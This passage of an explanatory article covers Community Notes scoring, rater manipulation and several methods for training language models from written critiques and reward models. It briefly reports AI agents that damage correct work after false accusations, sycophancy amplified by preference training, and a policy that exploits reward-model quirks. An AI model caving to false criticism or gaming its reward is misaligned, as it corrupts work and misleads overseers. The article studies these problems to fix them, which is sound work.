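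Bad raters who attacked only one side's notes could block all of that side's helpful notes once they made up about 20% of all raters, while the other side's notes were almost unaffected. Blocking 90% of the targeted side's helpful notes required between 5% and 19% of raters to be bad, depending on how polarised the raters were and whether they mostly rated their own side's notes. This selective damage is worse for training than general noise, because a reward model fitted to these verdicts would look accurate on half the notes but would have learned the attackers' preferences on the other half.

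These simulations probably overstate the risk to the whole system. The simulated attackers never misjudge a note, and an attack by 5% of the 1.3 million people who have rated notes would need 65,000 people. The simulations also cover only the core model. In *Gaming Consensus*, Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) list further defences at X, including detecting groups that rate together and holding provisionally helpful notes while they gather more ratings.

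But an attacker who cares about one note needs far fewer people. In Laprevotte's tests, a single established account could suppress 24.4% of the notes it targeted. Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes* reports that users on Telegram organised to push notes that had reached Helpful status back into "Needs More Ratings", where the public can't see them.

### Diligence scoring

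X applies the same idea to tags in a part of its system called diligence scoring. The input is whether a rater ticked a tag about accuracy or sourcing, such as "Incorrect information" or "Missing or unreliable sources". The model again separates out what the rater's viewpoint explains, so a complaint counts most when people with different viewpoints make it. X can then hold back a note that many people like but raters on both sides consider wrong or badly sourced.

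Two notes might each get 80% of their ratings from the right and 20% from the left. On the first, 30% of raters on each side tick "Incorrect information". On the second, 55% of raters on the right and 5% on the left tick it. The second note looks much worse by a plain count, with a complaint rate of 45% against 30%. Counting the sides equally gives 30% for both, and the large gap between the sides on the second note indicates that the complaints about it are partly political.

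Scoring by agreement across viewpoints makes feedback that names a fault more reliable for training. A partisan can easily tick "Incorrect information" as a pretext for rejecting an answer they dislike, and a developer who counts tags would then teach the model to recheck facts that were right. A tag is less likely to be a pretext when raters with different viewpoints agree on it, though agreement can't correct a mistake that both sides share.

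### Written critiques have no such score

The equation works because many people rate the same note and each of them rates many notes. A written critique usually has one author and no ratings. X knows the author's rater factor, but not whether people on the other side would agree with the critique. There are three obvious ways to find out.

One option is to give more weight to critics with a good record. Community Notes already does this for ratings, and there is some reason to try it for critiques, since suggestions from ideologically extreme users on Collaborative Notes were associated with smaller gains. But a record takes time to build. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, measured how closely each rater's scores follow the eventual estimate of a note's quality, using two random halves of the rater's history. The halves correlated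 at 0.89 for people with at least 500 ratings, but at only 0.33 for those with 20 to 50. Hardly anyone writes hundreds of critiques, so X would have to judge critics by their ratings, and people who rate well may not write good critiques. Someone with first-hand knowledge of a note's subject may also have never rated anything before.

Another way is to require the same complaint from both sides. This protects well against partisan pretexts, and a language model could match complaints that use different words. But most posts would get too few suggestions for this to work. Collaborative Notes attracted about one suggestion per post. If suggestions were spread at random and came equally from left and right, only about 15% of posts would have at least one from each side, and in most of those the two people would be complaining about different things.

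The remaining way is to make the suggested change and have people rate the revision. Nobody then has to trust the critic, and a partisan's suggestion can succeed if it is good. But this takes more ratings, and Collaborative Notes already have too few. In Goyal and colleagues' data, the standard model's predictions of individual ratings are typically off by about 0.29. With that much noise, each version would need about 100 ratings before an improvement of 0.08 in the average was clear. Fewer would be needed if the same people compared both versions. And if a revision adopts three suggestions, its score doesn't show which one helped.

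Combining tags with critiques looks more practical than any of these alone. If raters on both sides tick "Incorrect information", it is reasonable to give weight to factual critiques of that note, even from strangers or partisans. These critiques supply the detail that the tag lacks. The best way to check a claim like the one about Elm Street, though, is to read the council's notice. Agreement is more useful for suggestions about tone, relevance and missing context, where there may be no document to check.

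### Agreement is not accuracy

The scoring equation has no term for accuracy, so a false note can pass if both sides believe it. An accurate note can also fail because half the raters reject it. Suppose everyone on the left gives such a note 1 and the right gives it 0.10 on average, which makes the average 0.55 when the sides count equally. Truong and colleagues ran X's code on the real ratings and got a μ of 0.17. Subtracting this from 0.55 leaves an intercept of 0.38 if the raters are of average friendliness, which is below the threshold of 0.40 however many people rate the note.

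Something like this seems to have happened after the Los Angeles mayoral election. In *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, DiResta describes a false claim that one candidate had received none of 24,000 votes. One post making the claim got 4.6 million views. People and AI writers submitted more than 50 notes correcting it, but none reached Helpful status, even though there were plenty of ratings. In *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2026) argue that such failures follow from the design. They studied 1.9 million notes and 135 million ratings, with data on politics in 13 countries.

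In October 2026 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, reported that 93.1% of the posts in its sample of false claims about the US midterms had no Community Note. According to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026), 13 posts had one, which implies a sample of about 190. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's X 'Failed' to Flag 93% of False US Midterm Claims* (2026) adds that Musk had promoted four of the false claims.

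The figure shows that X left most of these posts uncorrected, but not why. Perhaps nobody wrote notes on them, too few people rated the notes, or the raters disagreed. Only disagreement supports the objection to scoring by agreement, and more writers and raters would address the other two problems.

Defenders can point out that medical professionals judged 97% of 205 COVID-19 notes shown on X to be accurate, according to *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford, 2025). The paper adds that contributors often rely on professional fact-checkers, so the accuracy may not be due to the crowd alone. This result is compatible with NewsGuard's, because a system can show very few false notes and still leave most false posts without a note, which is roughly what the Birdwatch designers chose.

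Agreement among raters doesn't guarantee accuracy in other countries either. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviewed the company's plans to expand its own version of Community Notes, warned that the program could publish misleading notes during elections in countries without free media. Raters there might agree because they had all read the same false reports.

Another defence of scoring by agreement across viewpoints is that readers trust notes. Laprevotte cites research in which people trusted notes more than bare warning labels, and other studies in which notes cut the resharing of misleading posts by 45% to 62%. People trusted the notes largely because they explained what was wrong with a post. That is a good reason to include explanations, but it doesn't show that readers would reject an accurate explanation just because raters on one side had voted against it.

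Professional fact-checking, the usual alternative, can be slow. During the 2022 midterms, the median fact-check by an institution came four days after a false story first appeared, and by then most people who would see the story had probably seen it.

### Proposed changes to the algorithm

Researchers have suggested several ways to publish more notes or make manipulation harder. Alimohammadi and colleagues would give more weight to raters whose ratings stay close to the model's predictions, whether or not they agree with the majority. This protects consistent dissenters, but Goyal and colleagues show that it would also shift influence from thoughtful moderates to extreme partisans, whose ratings are the easiest to predict.

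Goyal and colleagues instead add one number per rater, ρ_u, to the equation:

r = μ + i_u + ρ_u i_n + f_u f_n

A high ρ_u means that the rater's scores respond strongly to a note's quality after the model has accounted for friendliness and politics. Someone who votes purely on party lines gets a low ρ_u, because the political term already explains those votes. Raters with a higher ρ_u have more influence on a note's score. The median rater keeps about the same influence as now, while the bottom 1% have less than half.

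On 45 million ratings from the six months before the 2024 US election, the new model needed 26% to 40% fewer ratings to estimate a note's quality equally well. In simulated attacks, the scores of targeted notes also moved 8% to 39% less, on a squared measure. The reduction in ratings was measured on notes that eventually received at least 200 ratings, so it may not carry over to the typical note. The researchers also compared each model with its own later estimates. They acknowledge that a model that settled quickly on a wrong answer would do well on that test, so they ran another on synthetic data with known quality. When 30% of the raters were bad, the new model's error was about a quarter lower.

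Laprevotte proposes keeping the model unchanged and adding a rule based on precedent. X would show a note if its ratings were at least as strong, on eight measures covering both sides, as those of five notes it had already shown. In a replay of past data, the rule added 35,945 notes. Among ratings X had requested from randomly chosen contributors, 85.8% were "helpful" for the added notes, compared with 90.8% for the notes X had shown. Under the rule, a single account could suppress 5.6% of the notes it targeted, down from 24.4%, but five accounts working together could promote 17.7% of theirs, up from 4.0%.

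Both proposals would help most where people on the two sides already agree but X is slow to detect the agreement. They would help much less with the false vote count in Los Angeles, because they still measure quality by raters' approval. Under Goyal and colleagues' model, a rater who is right when most others are wrong could even lose influence.

Fact-checkers could measure how much this reduces accuracy by grading a random sample of contested notes without seeing their scores. The result matters for training as well as for readers, because a model rewarded for agreement also learns from the notes that raters reject. If many of those notes are true, the model will learn to avoid true statements that one side dislikes.

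## Turning critiques into revisions and training on them

Developers can use a critique to improve a text and then train the policy to imitate the improved version. How well this works depends on the critique, and many critiques are only partly right. Suppose a rater writes under the library note, "Elm Street reopened in March, and the city has 15 libraries, not 14." The rater is right that Elm Street reopened, so 12 branches are open, but reached 15 by wrongly counting a university library.

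### Imitation learning from language feedback

Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, introduced the basic recipe, which they later named imitation learning from language feedback:

1. A model writes a draft from a source, such as a long post that needs a summary.
2. A person writes a critique of the draft.
3. A model receives the source, the draft and the critique, and writes several revisions.
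4. A program picks the revision that seems to follow the critique best.
5. Developers fine-tune the policy to write that revision from the source alone.

If c is the source and x* the chosen revision, the last step adjusts the policy π to maximise

Σ log π(x* | c),

summed over all the sources. The draft and the critique don't appear in this formula, so the policy has to learn to write the better version on its first attempt.

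For the library note, the reviser might produce three versions. The first rewords the note and keeps the old figures. The second changes the number of open branches from 11 to 12. The third applies the whole critique, so it lists 15 libraries in the city, 13 of them open. The program picks the third because it follows the critique most fully. The policy is then trained on a note with two wrong figures, although the draft had only one.

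The mathematical argument for the recipe has a gap here. In principle, training should weight each revision by its quality divided by the probability that the reviser would write it. The researchers cannot calculate that probability, so they treat it as constant, arguing that human feedback is of high quality, and keep only the top-scoring revision.

Even the correct version of the library note would make an awkward training example, because nothing in the original post indicates that Elm Street reopened. A policy without web search can't learn to infer this, and may instead learn to invent recent updates. Scheurer and colleagues avoided the problem by testing the method on summaries, where the source contains everything the policy needs.

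### Results on summaries

In the first experiment, the researchers wrote critiques of 100 summaries of Reddit posts. A version of GPT-3 wrote 20 revisions of each summary, and a program kept the one closest in meaning to the critique. Evaluators preferred summaries from a model trained on these revisions to human-written ones 51% of the time, compared with 44% for a model trained on the first drafts. With 100 test posts, each figure has a standard error of about 5 points, so the difference could be due to chance.

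For *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023) paid annotators to write 5,000 critiques of summaries, each of which had to address the summary's most important shortcoming. For each summarized post, the same annotators also compared two other summaries and wrote an ideal one. Data collection and human evaluation cost $40,000.

The early success with 100 of the researchers' own critiques did not repeat with 100 critiques from annotators. This time, the trained model did worse than the model that had written the drafts. The researchers think their own critiques were easier to use because they often stated what the summary should include, while the annotators' critiques were more varied.

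Results improved with more critiques. The table shows how often evaluators preferred each model's summaries to human-written ones. The trained models had 5,000 examples.

| Model | Preferred to human summary |
|---|---|
| The model that wrote the drafts | 22.5% |
| GPT-3 trained on the drafts | 27.3% |
| GPT-3 trained on human summaries | 28.9% |
| GPT-3 trained on revisions | 31.3% |
| The same, with a reward model picking the best of 64 summaries | 50.8% |

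Training on revisions did slightly better than training on human summaries, although the human summaries were better texts. The revisions may have been easier for a model to imitate because a model wrote them. But the standard errors are about 1.7 points, so the lead is uncertain. The much larger jump in the last row was measured in a separate evaluation and came from adding a reward model trained on ordinary comparisons. Using that reward model to pick from 64 summaries by the untrained draft writer also gave better results than any fine-tuned model.

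The critiques account for a modest part of the gain. Evaluators preferred revisions to the drafts 59.4% of the time when the reviser had no critique, and 63.9% when it had one. Picking the best of five revisions raised this to 69.1%. None of the models in the table was trained on revisions made without critiques, so the experiment can't show how much the critiques added to training.

The method of picking revisions also did worse than choosing the longest one. A language model estimated the probability that each revision incorporated the critique, and its choice beat a random revision 56% of the time, compared with 65% for the longest revision.

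Later methods keep the sequence of draft, critique and revision, but models often write the critiques, because people can't comment on every answer a model produces during training. Some methods, including Song and colleagues', also replace fine-tuning on a fixed set of revisions with reinforcement learning.

### HelpSteer3

In *HelpSteer3*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected human critiques for NVIDIA on a much larger scale. More than 7,000 annotators from over 80 countries took part, and those who judged science or programming answers needed relevant qualifications. Three to five annotators each wrote a critique of 2 to 10 sentences on every chatbot answer, beginning with how helpful it was overall. They could check facts online but could not use language models.

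The researchers kept the three critiques that agreed most about helpfulness, because the outliers they read early on tended to be wrong. This is a sensible precaution against careless annotators, but for the library note it could discard the critique from the one annotator who knew that Elm Street had reopened.

Other annotators then edited the answers to follow the critiques. After cleaning, the data included critiques of 81,642 answers and edits of 14,461. For 3,274 answers, the researchers also paired a good edit with an unsatisfactory one. An edit counted as unsatisfactory if the editor made the changes they thought were needed instead of those the critiques asked for. If an editor looked up the number of libraries and left 14 in place, that edit might have counted as unsatisfactory. A model trained on these data therefore learns to follow critiques more than to check them.

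One copy of Llama 3.3 70B learned from these data to write critiques, and another learned to edit answers. At first the editor left about 30% of answers unchanged despite clear complaints. Human edits keep most of the original text, so copying it is an easy way to do well in training. Reinforcement learning with a reward model trained on the paired edits stopped the copying.

In the finished system, a third model answers the user's request and the feedback model writes ten critiques of the answer. A program discards any critiques that describe the answer as perfect and passes up to three of the rest to the editor. On Arena Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests, the system raised Llama 3.3 70B's score from 62.4 to 74.8. For Nemotron 70B, a stronger model, the score rose only from 85.0 to 87.0.

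To test whether the critiques mattered, Wang and colleagues trained an editor on the same edits without showing it the critiques. It scored 84.5 on Arena Hard, compared with 86.4 for an equivalent editor that saw them. On AlpacaEval, which has easier requests, the editor without critiques did better, by 67.4 to 64.4. They conclude that critiques help on hard tasks but not on simple ones. That seems plausible, but neither difference is large compared with its margin of error.

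More computation brought larger gains. The system scored 91.0 when it started with eight Nemotron answers and 16 useful critiques of each, and a reward model picked the best edit. Picking the best of 16 unedited answers took a similar amount of computation and scored 88.5. A newer model for picking answers raised the system's score to 92.7. When people compared this system with plain Nemotron on 44 requests, they preferred the system's answer on 16 and the plain one on 7, and rated the other 21 about the same. If the two were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 9% of the time.

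Finally, the researchers trained models to write the system's final answers directly, which amounts to imitation learning from language feedback with model-written critiques. Nemotron's own score rose from 85.0 to 88.4 without critiques when answering. Llama 3.3 70B's score rose from 62.4 to 88.8, but it also learned from a stronger model's drafts.

### Critics rewarded for better revisions

HelpSteer3's feedback model learned to imitate human critics, whether or not their critiques were useful. Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, instead reward a critic according to what happens when another model uses its critique. The other model writes M revisions, and a judge compares each with the original answer. The critique's utility is

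U = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_M) / M,

where s is 1 if the judge prefers the revision, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if the judge prefers the original. Yu and colleagues used five revisions per critique and had the judge compare each pair in both orders.

Suppose the half-right library critique leads to five revisions, of which three accept both halves and two accept only the true half. A judge with the council's list of branches would prefer only those two to the original note, so the critique's utility is 0.4. A critique that mentioned only Elm Street could score 1, so the critic would learn to leave out the false claim. Without the list, a judge might prefer all five revisions because they look more up to date, and the half-right critique would also score 1.

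For each answer, the critic writes four critiques, and training makes those with higher utility more likely. All four share any gain the reviser would get just from a second look, so that gain mostly cancels out when training compares them. The utility figures below still include it because they compare revisions with the original answers. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, 42.1% of the original answers were correct.

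| Source of critiques | Average utility | GSM8K accuracy after revision |
|---|---|---|
| None (the model revises alone) | 72.6% | 54.4% |
| Llama 3 8B, untrained as a critic | 75.8% | 58.1% |
| Llama 3 8B, trained on critiques a judge preferred | 72.9% | 60.8% |
| Llama 3 8B, trained on utility | 84.3% | 71.0% |
| Llama 3 70B, untrained as a critic | 82.2% | 76.1% |

The untrained 8B critic added little beyond a second look at the answer, but training it on utility clearly helped. The trained 8B critic had higher average utility than one almost nine times its size, though the larger critic led to more correct maths answers.

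People can prefer critiques that don't lead to better revisions. In a human evaluation, people preferred the critic trained on a judge's preferences to the untrained critics, but its critiques led to revisions of similar quality. It tended to analyse faults thoroughly and then give vague advice. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) cites earlier evidence that longer critiques can also contain more invented defects. If X let contributors vote on one another's suggestions, the most popular ones might therefore not be the ones that improve notes most.

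Rewarding a critic only for the revision can also make it push for too few changes or too many. Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, trained critics on maths problems with known answers. When the reward depended on whether the revised answer was right, the critic tended to encourage the answering model to keep its answer, even if it was wrong. They then tried a reward of 1 for fixing a wrong answer and only 0.2 for preserving a right one. This critic got more errors fixed but also led the model to abandon more right answers. They therefore trained the critic first to recognise whether an answer was right, and only then added a reward for the revision. With Qwen2.5-7B, the full method improved results by 9.0% on familiar kinds of task and 5.7% on new ones.

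### When models ignore correct critiques

Even a good critique helps only if the reviser acts on it. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models up to ten attempts at each question. After each failure, GPT-4.1 mini, which had the correct answer, explained the mistake without revealing the answer. Accuracy rose quickly for two to four rounds and then levelled off. On AIME 2024, a set of competition maths problems, even the best models ended 15 to 25 points below the accuracy they would have reached by using the feedback fully. Another model classified Claude 3.7's remaining errors on four tests and attributed 63% to 100% of them to "feedback resistance".

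"Resistance" may be too strong, because the category covers any failure to act on clear feedback. A model may identify which step is wrong and still be unable to do the calculation. In one task with unfamiliar rules for multiplication, no model exceeded 20% accuracy after ten attempts, which looks more like inability than resistance.

The strongest recent models can almost always revise a text successfully when the feedback is exact and the task is simple. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a program listed every remaining violation of rules on length, required words or sentence structure. Within eight revisions, GPT-5.6 Sol satisfied all the rules in 99.8% of cases and Claude Opus 5 in 99.0%. Smaller models varied widely. Llama 3.1 8B succeeded in 75.8% of cases, while Qwen3 32B, four times as large, succeeded in 56.0%.

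Most tasks are less clear-cut. *Seq@K* (Yen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus 5.5 to examine 842 revisions in four benchmarks. It found that 44% addressed all the feedback, 34% addressed some and 22% addressed none. Many revisions that addressed all the feedback still failed because they broke a requirement the previous version had met.

Critiques also helped more when the critic knew the grading criteria. In a set of tasks requiring specialist knowledge, models eventually met 73.8% of the requirements they had first missed if the critic had seen the criteria. If it had not, they met 36.8%, about the same as when they started afresh each time (36.5%). Contributors on X have an advantage here because the people who write suggestions can also rate the result, so each of them knows at least one rater's criteria.

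*In-Place Feedback* (2025) suggests making a critique more effective by deleting the faulty passage before the model continues. This worked better than leaving the passage in the conversation and criticising it, even when the feedback didn't include the right answer. For the library note, a developer could remove "The other 11 are open" before asking for a new sentence.

### When models obey wrong critiques

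Models also revise work that was already right. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) found that when AI agents were falsely told their completed work was faulty, they damaged it in up to 60% of runs. Weaker models admitted to the invented fault and acted on it, while stronger ones made changes even after finding evidence that the work was right.

This is a form of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. Preference training can make it worse. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that sycophancy increases when agreeable answers are overrepresented among high-reward answers.

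But a model that never gives way can't be corrected. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, asked four small models multiple-choice questions and responded to every answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Let a be the share of first answers that were right, k the share of right answers that the model then abandoned, and c the share of wrong answers that it corrected. The change in accuracy is

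(1 − a)c − ak,

so the challenge helps only if a is below c / (c + k).

When Qwen3-4B was challenged on its answers and had room for a full reply, it corrected 43.2% of its wrong answers and abandoned 13.6% of its right ones. At those rates, a challenge raises accuracy if fewer than 76% of the first answers are right. Qwen3-4B started at 66%, and its accuracy rose by 5.7 points. When Lee limited replies to 96 tokens, the model corrected only 12.3% of its errors and accuracy didn't improve. A model therefore needs room to reason about a critique before deciding what to change.

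Lee challenged every answer, whereas raters choose what to criticise. For their critiques, a should therefore be the share of criticised draft notes that were right. If raters mostly object to faulty notes, a is low, and passing on even a vague complaint should help. If partisans mostly object to accurate notes, a might be 90%, and with Qwen3-4B's rates, acting on their complaints would lower accuracy by about 8 percentage points.

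Making a model less likely to change its answers doesn't solve the problem, because it also corrects fewer of its mistakes. In a test that allowed no reasoning, Lee altered Qwen3-4B's internal activity until it stopped abandoning right answers. The share of wrong answers it corrected fell from 13.8% to 1.5%.

*Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026) therefore scores both kinds of error together. One of its measures, balanced accuracy, averages the share of correct parts that the reviser keeps despite mistaken criticism and the share of faulty parts that it fixes after valid criticism. On the library note, a good reviser scores 100% by keeping the total of 14 and changing the number of open branches from 11 to 12. A reviser that ignores the critique scores 50%. One that accepts both halves of the critique and writes "13 of 15" scores zero, because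 the false total also makes the number of open branches wrong.

Switching from a wrong answer to a right one isn't always a sign of good judgment, either. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) uses convincing but invented support for both right and wrong answers. A model that accepts the invented source for a right answer has improved its answer, but it might accept an equally false source for a wrong one.

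### Filters for accepting a critique

A developer can decide which critiques to use by checking the facts first, asking a judge whether the revision is better, relying on the past record of similar critiques, or having people rate the result.

Checking facts first handles the half-right critique best because it can separate the two claims. The council's notice confirms that Elm Street reopened, and its branch list shows 14 libraries, so only the first claim should reach the reviser. This check is probably safer as a separate step. In the false-accusation experiments, having an agent verify its work from scratch offered no protection. A rule about evidence did reduce false admissions, and controls outside the model blocked the damage after an agent had accepted the accusation. But fact-checking can't settle complaints about tone or relevance.

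A judge can consider those complaints, but its choice depends on the question the developer asks. Scheurer and colleagues' recipe asks whether a revision follows the critique, which favours "13 of 15". Asking which version is better avoids that bias, but a judge without the list of branches may still choose wrongly.

Narrower questions may work better. In their instructions to human annotators, Don-Yehiya and colleagues distinguish revisions that ignore the feedback, those that claim a fix without making it, and those that make the fix but break something else. A judge could be given the list of branches and asked to check for each of these problems separately.

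Once a developer has enough data, the filter that takes the least work is to select critiques by how well their type has done in the past. De and colleagues' proposal for Collaborative Notes would favour the types of suggestion that have been associated with higher scores. But this filter would let through the false half of the library critique, because both halves challenge a claim, which is one of the more successful types. The past record is more useful for deciding which critiques to check first.

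Ratings of the revised note come closest to measuring what X wants to know, but they are slow to collect and scarce. Raters who don't know how many libraries the city has may also rate "13 of 15" as highly as "12 of 14".

How strict the filter should be depends on the cost of each mistake. If a correct change brings a benefit b and a wrong one does harm h, a developer should accept a claim when the probability that it is true exceeds

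h / (b + h).

If adding an error to a note is as bad as leaving one uncorrected, the threshold is 50%. If it is three times as bad, the threshold is 75%. For training, the threshold should probably be higher still, because the policy may repeat a learned error in many later notes.

For most notes, it makes sense to check factual claims first, have a judge look for new faults in the revision, and save human ratings for versions that pass. The library note would then correctly list 12 of 14 branches as open. Before training on it, the developer should add the council's notice to the source material, so that the policy can learn to take the current number from a document rather than guess that a branch has reopened.

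## Using critiques to train reward models

Critiques can also help train the reward models that stand in for raters. Many newer reward models, called generative reward models, write a critique of the texts before choosing between them. Developers usually train these models with an outcome reward, which depends only on whether the final choice matches a human's.

A reward model that is rewarded only for choosing the better of two texts can earn that reward half the time by guessing. Suppose it compares two library notes, one with the old figure of 11 open branches and one with the correct figure of 12. If it chooses the second note because it is shorter, it gets the same reward as if it had identified the outdated figure, and training makes both the correct choice and the bad reason for it more likely.

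Lucky guesses can outnumber sound judgments among the rewarded critiques. If a reward model finds the real difference between two texts in 20% of its attempts and guesses in the rest, it will be right 60% of the time, and two-thirds of its correct verdicts will be lucky guesses. Outcome reward still favours sound reasons on average, since they earn 1 every time and a guess earns an average of 0.5. But a shortcut can narrow that gap. If the longer text wins three out of four comparisons, a model can average 0.75 by always praising length, without looking for the real difference.

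### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared models' critiques with those of the human annotators in NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 collection. When the model chose the right answer, its critique was still flawed 26.1% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44.2% for a small specialised reward model. In maths problems, bad working almost never led to a right answer, because there are so many possible answers.

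"Flawed" here means the critique had little overlap with the human's main arguments. This measure agreed with the researchers' own labels on 45 of 49 critiques. If it mislabels flawed and unflawed critiques at the same rate, Gemini's true rate of flawed critiques would be about 21%.

The share of right verdicts with wrong reasons depends a good deal on what counts as a wrong reason. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also used HelpSteer3 but tested whether a critique identified the decisive reason in a summary of the human critiques. By that test, only 12.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's right verdicts had wrong reasons. Rates for other models ranged from 5.6% for Gemini 3 Pro to 59.0% for RRM-32B, another specialised reward model. Gemini 3 Pro's rate is probably too low, because it also wrote the summaries and judged whether the critiques matched them.

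*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a model choosing the better response for the wrong reason. A user asked for adverts of up to 100 characters for a product called Tips. One set of adverts broke the limit and never mentioned the product, and OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both preferred the other set. o3 cited both faults, but o3-mini praised the emoji and the heading "Under 100 Characters" without counting any characters. The researchers call this "deceptive alignment", but that term usually refers to a model hiding its real goals during training, and o3-mini seems only to have been careless.

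A reward model that reasons carelessly can harm the policy trained with it. Lai and colleagues trained two copies of one policy, one with Qwen3-14B as the reward model and the other with RRM-32B. The two reward models chose correctly about equally often on HelpSteer3 (74.1% and 74.7%), but 40.0% of Qwen3-14B's right verdicts had wrong reasons, compared with 59.0% of RRM-32B's. Both policies earned increasing reward during training. On outside tests, the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the performance of the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed. That policy had probably found features that RRM-32B rewarded but that had little to do with quality.

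Lai and colleagues go further and argue that accuracy is a poor guide to how useful a reward model will be. On HelpSteer3, they report a correlation of 0.37 between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the policy it trains. The correlation is 0.95 when they count a verdict as correct only if the reasons for it are also right. This difference depends heavily on the run that collapsed. For the other six reward models whose policies they score, the correlations are about 0.81 and 0.90. Counting reasons still predicts policy quality slightly better, but accuracy alone predicts it far better than 0.37 suggests.

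Outcome reward can also make reasons worse. When Lai and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B this way, its accuracy on HelpSteer3 rose from 74.1% to 75.5%, but the share of its correct verdicts that had wrong reasons rose from 40.0% to 46.9%. For the smaller Qwen3-8B, that share hardly changed. Wang, Liu and colleagues found that after outcome-only training, the share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. The model seems to have picked a winner first and then written praise for it.

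### Rewarding overlap with a human critique

A process reward scores the quality of a critique's reasons separately from its verdict. The simplest way to get one might be to ask another model whether the critique is correct. Wang, Wang and colleagues tried this on their 49 labelled critiques. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 73% of them correctly, and the cheaper GPT-5 mini 49%. When the same models instead compared each critique with the human's main arguments, their accuracy rose to 92% and 86%. So the human critiques contained information that the models did not work out on their own.

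Their method, RM-NLHF, turns that comparison into a reward:

1. A language model extracts the core arguments from the human critique and from the reward model's critique. An argument is core if it could justify the choice by itself. If the human found a fatal error, such as a serious factual mistake, only that error counts.
2. It counts the arguments that match, which must be about the same text and point in the same direction.
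3. It calculates precision (the share of the reward model's arguments that match) and recall (the share of the human's arguments that the reward model found), and combines them into an F1 score.
4. A right verdict earns 1, plus a bonus if the F1 score is above 0.5. A wrong verdict earns 0, and an answer in the wrong format earns −1.

Both parts of the F1 score, precision and recall, are necessary. Suppose a human preferred one note because it was clearer and had a better source, and the reward model lists six arguments, including those two. Its recall is 100% but its precision is only 33%, so its F1 score is exactly 0.5 and it gets no bonus. When the researchers rewarded recall alone, the reward model learned to list many criticisms. Later in training, it also began to repeat the same criticism, so the researchers told the scoring model to give repetitive critiques a zero.

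Most collections of comparisons have no human critiques. Of the 164,062 pairs in the main experiment, only 36,255 had them. For the rest, the researchers trained a second model, MetaRM, to predict from a comparison and the reward model's critique what reward that critique would have earned if a human critique had been available. MetaRM has to be updated throughout training because the reward model's style of criticism changes, which makes old predictions outdated. In a smaller trial on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, average accuracy on seven tests was 61.7% when pairs without human critiques received only the outcome reward, 62.7% with a fixed MetaRM and 63.6% with an updated one.

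In the main experiment, the process reward improved a 7-billion-parameter model on all seven tests. The paper reports an average of 64.8% for this model, but the seven scores it lists average 63.4%. That is about two points above the 61.6% average of the comparable model without the process reward, a useful but modest gain.

The critiques changed more noticeably. The RM-NLHF reward model used 4,436 different adjectives and verbs in its critiques of HelpSteer3 answers, compared with 1,633 for the model trained only on outcomes. Words such as "incorrect" and "unusable" became more common, while "comprehensive" and "clear" became rarer. This makes the critiques more specific, though not necessarily more accurate. In a further test, policies trained with the two reward models answered the same difficult requests. Four model judges preferred the RM-NLHF policy's answer 52% of the time on average,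 and the other policy's 39%.

### Stricter rewards for matching reasons

Wang, Liu and colleagues developed another reward for consistency with human reasons, which later work calls RC-GRPO. They had GPT-5 break each set of human critiques into separate, specific points. The reward model lists its own reasons in order of importance, and each reason can match at most one human point, so a broad reason can't count more than once.

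The score, called average precision, also depends on where the matches come in the list. Each matching reason contributes the fraction of reasons up to and including it that match. The score is the sum of these fractions divided by the number of human points. Suppose there are two human points and the reward model lists three reasons. If the first and third match, the score is (1 + 2/3) / 2 = 0.83. If the second and third match, it is (1/2 + 2/3) / 2 = 0.58. The reward model therefore scores higher when it lists the important reasons first.

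RC-GRPO multiplies this score by the outcome reward, whereas RM-NLHF adds its bonus. Under RC-GRPO, a right verdict without a matching reason therefore earns zero, the same as a wrong verdict. R-Align gives a reward of 1 if the verdict is right and another model finds the decisive reason in the critique, and 0 otherwise. Both rules avoid rewarding lucky guesses, but they also give no credit for a sound reason that the human didn't mention. RM-NLHF withholds only the bonus in that case.

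Both strict methods did better than outcome-only reward in their developers' own tests. With RC-GRPO, a 14-billion-parameter model averaged 82.9% across two benchmarks, compared with 76.8% for outcome-only training. RC-GRPO also raised a model's overlap with human reasons from 25% to 37% on HelpSteer3, while outcome-only training lowered it to 21%. On creative writing, which another group of annotators had judged, the overlap rose only from 24% to 25%, so little of what the model learned about human reasons carried over. R-Align cut the share of Qwen3-14B's correct verdicts that had wrong reasons to 29.2%.

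### EnGRICH, step by step

RM-NLHF and RC-GRPO reduce each human critique to a score. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps more of each critique by using human critiques to learn which points a good critique should cover. Training requires two helper models, one that writes rubrics and one that checks critiques against them, but the finished reward model works without either.

Before the main training, a strong model turns each human critique into a short list of key points. For a pair of library notes, these might include that the first omits the total number of branches and that the second gives a date for the closures. The rubric writer learns to produce these lists, or rubrics, from the request and the two answers, without seeing the critique or the human's choice. It can then write rubrics for comparisons that have no human critique.

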